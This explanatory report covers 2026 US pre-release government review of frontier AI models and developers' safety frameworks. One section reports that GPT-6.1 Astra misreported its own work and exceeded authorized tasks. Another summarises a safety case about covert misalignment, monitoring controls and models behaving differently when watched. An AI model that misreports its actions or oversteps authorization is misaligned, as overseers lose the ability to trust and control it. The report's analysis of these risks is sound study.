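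The government and Anthropic ended the dispute by negotiation. On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the license requirement for Mythos 5, the more dangerous of the two models. Fable 5 was still unavailable to all customers. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day after 19 days offline. Mythos 5 remained available only to a small group of American organizations, and Anthropic continued to consult the government about adding others, although it no longer needed a license.

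Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign its own engineers to help with the tests, provide computing power, and tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks. These promises are voluntary, but the company made them just after seeing what the alternative could be.

### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach the military intelligence services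 of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Both are hard to apply to a chatbot. A customer in Canada who uses Fable sends it text and gets text back, while the model stays on computers that Anthropic controls. The department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or source code. Congress is considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks this authority now. Mayer Brown also finds no precedent for using the military intelligence rule against every foreigner.

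American rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers whether the Commerce Department could use this rule to treat access to Fable as an export. Users never see Fable's weights or code, but a foreign laboratory could collect enough answers to train a copy by distillation. The essay finds the argument weak because the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a patient engineer can partly reconstruct its source code.

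The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised the possibility that a single answer could also be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make something already on the control list. That reasoning might apply to an answer about a weapon, but the letter restricted whole models and did not identify any such item.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to rule on them. The department could therefore try the same method again without knowing whether it is legal. In a June 18 letter, members of Congress had asked who would decide when to restore access, whether other developers would get similar letters, and whether the department would go through the public rulemaking that the 2018 act requires for general controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo,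 2026).

### The limit on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's experience was milder. It had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6 Sol before the launch, and officials asked it to start with a small group of customers. On June 26 it gave access to about 20 customers, whose names it had shared with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It agreed to the request because it thought this was the fastest way to a general release.

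No published order required OpenAI to limit the release, so the limit's legal basis was the company's consent. But OpenAI consented two weeks after the government forced a competitor's models offline, which gave it good reason to expect trouble if it refused.

The general release began on July 9, 13 days later. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). Altman said that Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part in the approval, and that reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. Neither side has published a list of those concerns, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 13 days made the model safer.

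### The unpublished framework

On August 3, a White House official told reporters that the government had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not release it. The official said the framework was unclassified, but that the government did not have to share it with everyone. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. Altman, however, said that OpenAI had submitted Astra and that the process was "productive".

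The framework's scope is only partly public. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the framework covers only the most advanced American models and leaves out cheaper ones. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering models whose code is not public.

Protect Democracy sued four federal agencies on September 1 under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis, the names of the companies and trusted partners, and the rules for choosing them, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a program created under the same order in which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. The White House defended some secrecy, saying that national security tests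 may contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

Protect Democracy and the government reached an agreement in September, and Protect Democracy narrowed its request. The government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes an October 30 letter in which the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. One is a seven-page document dated July 31 and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".

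The government cited three exemptions for the framework, covering classified information, information protected by another law, and privileged communications within the government. The first is hard to reconcile with the official's statement in August that the framework was unclassified, unless officials have since classified it or only part of it is secret. The third is also open to challenge if, as Protect Democracy says, officials had already shown the framework to AI companies.

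### Bills in Congress

The American AI Security Act would put a review like this into law. The NSA would have 30 days to examine a model and could extend the review by another 30. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model.

If developers needed official approval to release a model, officials could block it indefinitely by doing nothing, whether because they were overworked or because they disliked the company. If developers may instead release the model once a deadline passes, officials who want to stop it have to reach a decision and defend it. American merger law works similarly. Companies notify the government of a large merger and may usually complete it after 30 days unless officials ask for more information or go to court. The drawback is that an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time. Congress could reduce that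 risk by paying for enough testers and by pausing the deadline when a developer withholds information.

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, treats the proposed FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address the problems that the June restrictions exposed. The center wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, courts could review it, and Congress could overrule it.

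Other proposals are less direct. A draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier models. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act might be the most powerful, because it would give the Commerce Department a firmer legal basis for orders like the one it sent to Anthropic. It would not create a procedure for reviewing models.

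### Whether approval should be compulsory

Supporters of compulsory approval can point to three gaps that the Congressional Research Service lists in a voluntary system: a major developer might refuse to take part, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the dangers. Only a compulsory system fixes the first gap, which is the most worrying because a developer with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

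Early access to a model is also useful even if officials never block a release. They can use the model to find and fix flaws in power grids and banks before attackers have the same tool. Semafor's columnist regards this head start as the real purpose of the American framework, since nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe.

Formal approval before release might have been weak evidence that Fable 5 was safe. Anthropic says it spent weeks before the launch testing the model's safeguards with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private firms, for thousands of hours in total. The Commerce Department still ordered the model offline three days after release because someone else had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Approval would not have removed the bypass, so a government that can approve models also needs a fair way to reconsider when new evidence appears.

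Industry's main objection is delay. Anthropic released new versions of Mythos in June, September and November 2026, so a 60-day review could take up most of the time between two versions. The review would add less delay if officials tested the model alongside the company's own staff, as the British and American institutes have done. Delay also affects defenders and attackers differently. Both lose access to the new model, but an attacker can use a slightly weaker one from elsewhere, while a hospital may have been counting on the new one to find flaws in its software. Giving trusted defenders early access, as the June order envisages, partly addresses this problem, but it helps only the organizations that officials select, and small software projects may never hear about it.

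Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the NSA's exact questions could train its model to do well or badly on them, and the questions might reveal how American agencies attack foreign computers. But the government can keep the questions secret and still make the procedure public. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments should review such models and points to the export rules for encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths at which those rules applied and kept its assessment methods classified. It could similarly publish a compute figure or a list of abilities that triggers a review, along with the time limits and possible outcomes. Developers would then know what to expect, and outsiders could check whether the government had treated two companies alike.

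Unequal treatment is the most serious worry about the present system, which the Center for American Progress calls licensing in all but name. The Center imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or holds back a company while approving a rival in which the president's family has invested. Both cases are hypothetical, but the administration had been in a legal dispute with Anthropic since February over the military's use of the company's models. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained in June that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with no law or process.

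The events of June do not prove that the government was punishing Anthropic. Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the bypass, whereas OpenAI had not yet launched Sol, so officials only had to make a request to OpenAI. But nobody outside the government can rule out retaliation, because the order gave no detailed reasons and no court reviewed it before it took effect. A law with published criteria, written reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal would make abuse harder. Anthropic, which lost more than any other company from the June order, supports letting the government block unsafe releases under those conditions. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* also recommends that Congress define each agency's role and put CAISI in charge of evaluation, whereas the June order relies mainly on intelligence and cyber-defense agencies.

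Those safeguards might also help such a law survive in court. The First Amendment makes American judges suspicious of any rule that requires permission before publication, and developers could argue that a model or its answers are a form of speech. In 1965 the Supreme Court held that a state could require films to be approved before they were shown only if the review was brief and a court could promptly overturn the decision. Judges might set the same conditions for reviews of AI models.

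Foreign and open models are harder to control. An American agency can stop a company from selling a model in the United States, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Holding back a stronger model also achieves little when weaker ones can do the same harm, and Kimi K2.7 could reproduce everything in the one demonstration that worried officials about Fable. The case for review is stronger when a model can do something no other model can. The Center for American Progress notes that three American developers have a clear lead, so their newest models are the most likely to have such a capability. Reviewing such a model would give defenders some time before foreign developers caught up.

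A review law should also cover American developers that plan to publish their weights, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. If Protect Democracy's description is right, the framework covers hosted models, which a company can still withdraw, but leaves out open ones.

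## How test results shape the release decision

In most cases, the company that made a frontier model decides whether it is safe enough to release. The company's safety framework sets out how to decide, and the steps usually come in the same order. If a model scores above the warning level on a biology test, for example, staff use that score and other evidence to judge whether the model has reached a capability threshold. If it has, the framework calls for safeguards such as filters or tighter security around the weights. Staff then test the safeguards, estimate the remaining risk, and send the case to whoever can approve the release.

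A high score prompts debate about releasing a model but does not determine the decision. GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack, and OpenAI still released it, with safeguards. Weeks later, the company shelved the next version for reasons unrelated to hacking scores.

### Who decides and who can object

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. The board and the Trust must approve the decision in advance only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the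 company's listing documents as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the unredacted risk report, and staff can anonymously report suspected breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks a decision was reckless even though it followed the rules can comment on the draft report but cannot block the decision.

OpenAI has two frameworks. It calls its *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach to severe risks (OpenAI, 2026). Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets European and Californian rules, and is the only one of the two that uses the laws' compute thresholds. Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls the compliance framework weaker than Anthropic's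 main policy and says it has no binding provisions on internal use. The difference could matter in court because California punishes a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the law, so a promise made only in another document may be harder to enforce.

| Question | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025; a rewrite began in August 2026) | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
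| Who decides? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | A company governance body |
| Who can object? | Staff can report breaches; the Trust can demand an outside review | Staff can raise concerns; the board can reverse a decision | The internal bodies that review the safety argument |
| What stops a release or a training run? | Nothing automatic; the company promises delay only in two situations that depend on rivals | At High, no release without sufficient safeguards; at Critical, safeguards during development too | At a critical capability level, no general release until the governance body accepts the safety argument |
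| Can a rival's conduct weaken the rules? | Yes, because the promises to delay may not apply | Yes, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards; OpenAI must announce the change | Yes, the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt them |

### When a rival goes first

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise that, whatever its competitors did, it would not train or release a model without adequate safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, the company will now not stop work on a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable one.

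Under its policy, Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case Anthropic must match their precautions. If even one careless competitor is close behind, neither promise applies, and Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause.

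That case is also the most likely. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a careful developer who stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its influence on research and policy. But every developer can make this argument. If five companies each release a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total chance is about 4.9%. Each company can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce it only to 3.9%, so all five continue, although stopping together would remove the risk.

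The requirement for board and Trust approval is meant to discourage casual use of this argument. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a further benefit, that the company can tell the public the industry's overall risk is unacceptable even while going ahead itself. OpenAI's version adds a useful condition that the company must keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

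In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it broke the old promise, but argues that people had relied on that promise and that companies will now find it harder to make agreements with each other. This difficulty matters because Anthropic's remaining promises depend on developers being able to trust each other's claims about safety.

### What a safety case looks like

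A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways and offshore oil platforms. A safety case includes an explanation of what each test result is supposed to prove, which a list of results lacks, so a reviewer can look for steps in the argument that fail. Google DeepMind's framework requires a safety case before the general release of a model that has reached a critical capability level.

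Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a real example, which argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. In simplified form:

1. The models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about should do little harm.
3. Severe misalignment that runs through all of a model's behavior, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely.
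4. Hidden misalignment that appears only in certain situations should also do little harm.
5. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other controls would probably stop it.
6. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.

The claim about severe, unnoticed misalignment is probably the weakest. Anthropic supports it with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training methods designed to cause trouble, a review of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. Anthropic says each of these alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but concludes from all of them together that it is "very unlikely".

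Combining the four works well if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each would miss a badly misaligned model 30% of the time. All four would miss it less than 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but still 30% of the time if they all fail for the same reason. The alignment tests and experience with earlier models share a weakness, because both depend heavily on how models behave when they may suspect that someone is watching.

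Anthropic also considers its controls, which serve as a backup, only "somewhat likely" to stop a model with this kind of misalignment, compared with "likely" for most of the milder kinds. The company had Claude review the assessment too, which may catch errors but adds little independent support when Claude is the model under suspicion.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. On September 28, the day before its developer conference, the company said it had shelved the model. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks people had authorized without checking first.

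Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization and telling users about its work. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but could not identify them. The model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a hard task, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. These changes may be connected, because a model that has learned to persist is more likely to exceed its instructions when the permitted approach fails.

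OpenAI has not published the standard that the model failed to meet, so outsiders can't tell what score would have been good enough, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had to meet the same standard. The capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement, so a model could be below all of them and still misreport its work.

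The decision is good evidence that a bad test result can stop a launch, even at an awkward moment. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if safety conflicted with profit. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports its work, so the company also had a commercial reason to hold the model back. OpenAI would face a harder choice with a model that was honest and popular but slightly too helpful to people making viruses.

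OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The launch was planned for October and the replacement came out in November, which fits that account but suggests a delay of only weeks.

### What Anthropic's research threshold triggered

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation as a plausible main cause and further acceleration likely.

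A company's researchers could become twice as productive without bringing it near the threshold of a doubled pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 81 times. If compute still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic improvement.

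On November 9, 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. The next day, it declared the threshold met in an amended filing for its stock market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the first concerns a single model, while the filing concerns future models and the company's overall rate of progress. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July.

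Acting on expectations makes sense here because a company that waits for benchmarks may act too late. Benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is finished. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and the filing does not specify which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop any training or withdraw any model. Its policy calls instead for five things:

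- ambitious research projects on security against the best-equipped attackers
- complete records of critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or models
- systematic alignment assessments, including study of the models' internal workings
- an internal team that finds jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined
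- published risk reports on this work, with review by at least one outside expert

Anthropic had begun some of this early, and says it had launched the security projects by April (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the jailbreak goal on October 6 with an automated system, which it compared with bug bounties on its biological weapons filters.

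The policy also recommends much stronger measures for the whole industry, such as protection against the most capable state hackers and limits on what even the chief executive can do with a model. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow these recommendations alone. It is unclear whether the promises about rivals now apply. They cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold, and Anthropic says it met the threshold because of models it has yet to build.

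The policy did not require the training delay and the pause in releases that Anthropic announced three weeks later. Eadicicco reports that the company is using the time to move technical staff to safety work and build computing systems that better protect model weights. These steps went further than thezvi had expected from the October filing, which he read as a plan to slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

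EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes Anthropic's planned policy proposal on the speed of research. The company is also considering changes to its own policy to keep people in control of model development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*.

### The choices between release and refusal

A developer that is unsure about a model can keep it inside the company, give it to selected partners, sell access to the public through its own servers, or publish the weights, and each choice depends on different evidence.

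Jailbreak tests matter less for internal use, because employees may already have a version that does not refuse. The company mainly needs to know how the model behaves with access to valuable systems and whether staff would notice if it misbehaved. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework extends its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analyzed.

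A developer that releases a model only to selected partners relies on knowing who the users are. Anthropic does this with Mythos. *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and institutions expected to get Mythos 5 when it returned in June after the government's restrictions. The US approval also covered those organizations' foreign employees, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic gets US approval to bring back Claude Mythos 5*. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to approved American organizations.

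The vetting then becomes a safeguard that also has to be tested. A hospital with weak passwords could let an attacker use the less restricted model. The developer should therefore check whether its partners have a good reason for wanting the model and how well they protect their accounts.

When a developer opens general access to a model through its own servers, it can no longer vet most users, so it relies on the filters. If testers break the filters easily, the developer can keep access limited to its partners while it repairs the filters.

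Releasing a model's weights openly removes most of these controls, so a developer has to change the model itself. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026. The Next Web reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the training data, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The reduced score was still well above the previous model's 33%.

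Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still did much better than its predecessor, which failed 67%. Much of its hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and reasoning, which Moonshot could not remove without making the model worse at ordinary work.

Moonshot published the weights on November 4, 12 days after the launch. Anyone can now train the model further on the missing material, so 81% is closer to an attacker's starting point than to an upper limit. A better test would retrain the model for hacking before release and measure the result. OpenAI did this in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, and found that even the retrained version stayed below OpenAI's High threshold. Launching a hosted version first is still useful because outsiders can report problems while the developer can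 still decide not to publish the weights, but 12 days is very little time for that.

An open release also affects other companies' decisions. Once people can download a capable model, a competitor can argue that its own model adds little danger, and the frameworks' clauses on rivals allow this argument.

### Commercial pressure on testing

Developers have financial reasons to release on time. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic had $70.7 billion in purchase commitments and leases due in the year to September 2027, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. The company owes this money, about $1.4 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. But investors do not always punish a delay. WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the postponed training run.

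Testing time is easy to cut. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a preset launch date. OpenAI admitted that the launch had been stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers who had been given months with GPT-4 now had only days with newer models. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. This is a reasonable answer for fixed sets of questions, but much less so for red-teaming, where people need time to invent new attacks.

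Giving testers more time can also mean testing less often. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model make several attempts. It said the delay improved the tests and the risk was minimal, then extended the interval to six months. The longer interval probably allowed better work, but models could also improve more between thorough checks.

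Developers sometimes publish safety evidence only after releasing a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety report weeks later. The company said that the launch was experimental and that it had tested the model beforehand, but people were already using the model before they could check that claim. Testing can also continue after launch, as it did with ChatGPT Agent.

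Companies also revise their safety rules as their models approach the limits those rules set. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define the fourth of its AI Safety Levels, the tiers of protection it used at the time, before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current policy did define the abilities that would require the fourth level. It had disclosed the change two months earlier in its revision history, though few customers read such records.

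Just over a week before the same release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for the third level so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company argued that few employees could steal a model, and that people were more likely to get help with biological weapons through a jailbreak than through theft. That argument is plausible, but because the change came so late, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard.

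The research threshold has changed even more often. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed the old version. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. In April it specified that "doubling" referred to the pace of progress in AI abilities, not the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI greatly accelerated research but other factors slowed down and the overall pace stayed the same.

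Anthropic called the April change a clarification and said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". Both changes excluded cases that a reader might have counted before. But Anthropic also published a sabotage report for Opus 4.6 even though it judged the model had not crossed the old threshold, and it declared the new threshold met in November without waiting for proof. It looks more like Anthropic was struggling to define something new than moving the threshold whenever a model got close.

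Amodei responded to the broader accusation of retreat by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos. thezvi agrees that these were costly but thinks the company had to make some of them for other reasons.

A developer that weakens a threshold could reduce the suspicion that it did so to help a failing model pass by applying the change only to models whose training begins after the change is published. It could then still correct a bad definition, but not for the benefit of a model that was about to fail. In urgent cases, the developer could ask an outside evaluator to confirm publicly that the old rule was mistaken before the new one takes effect.
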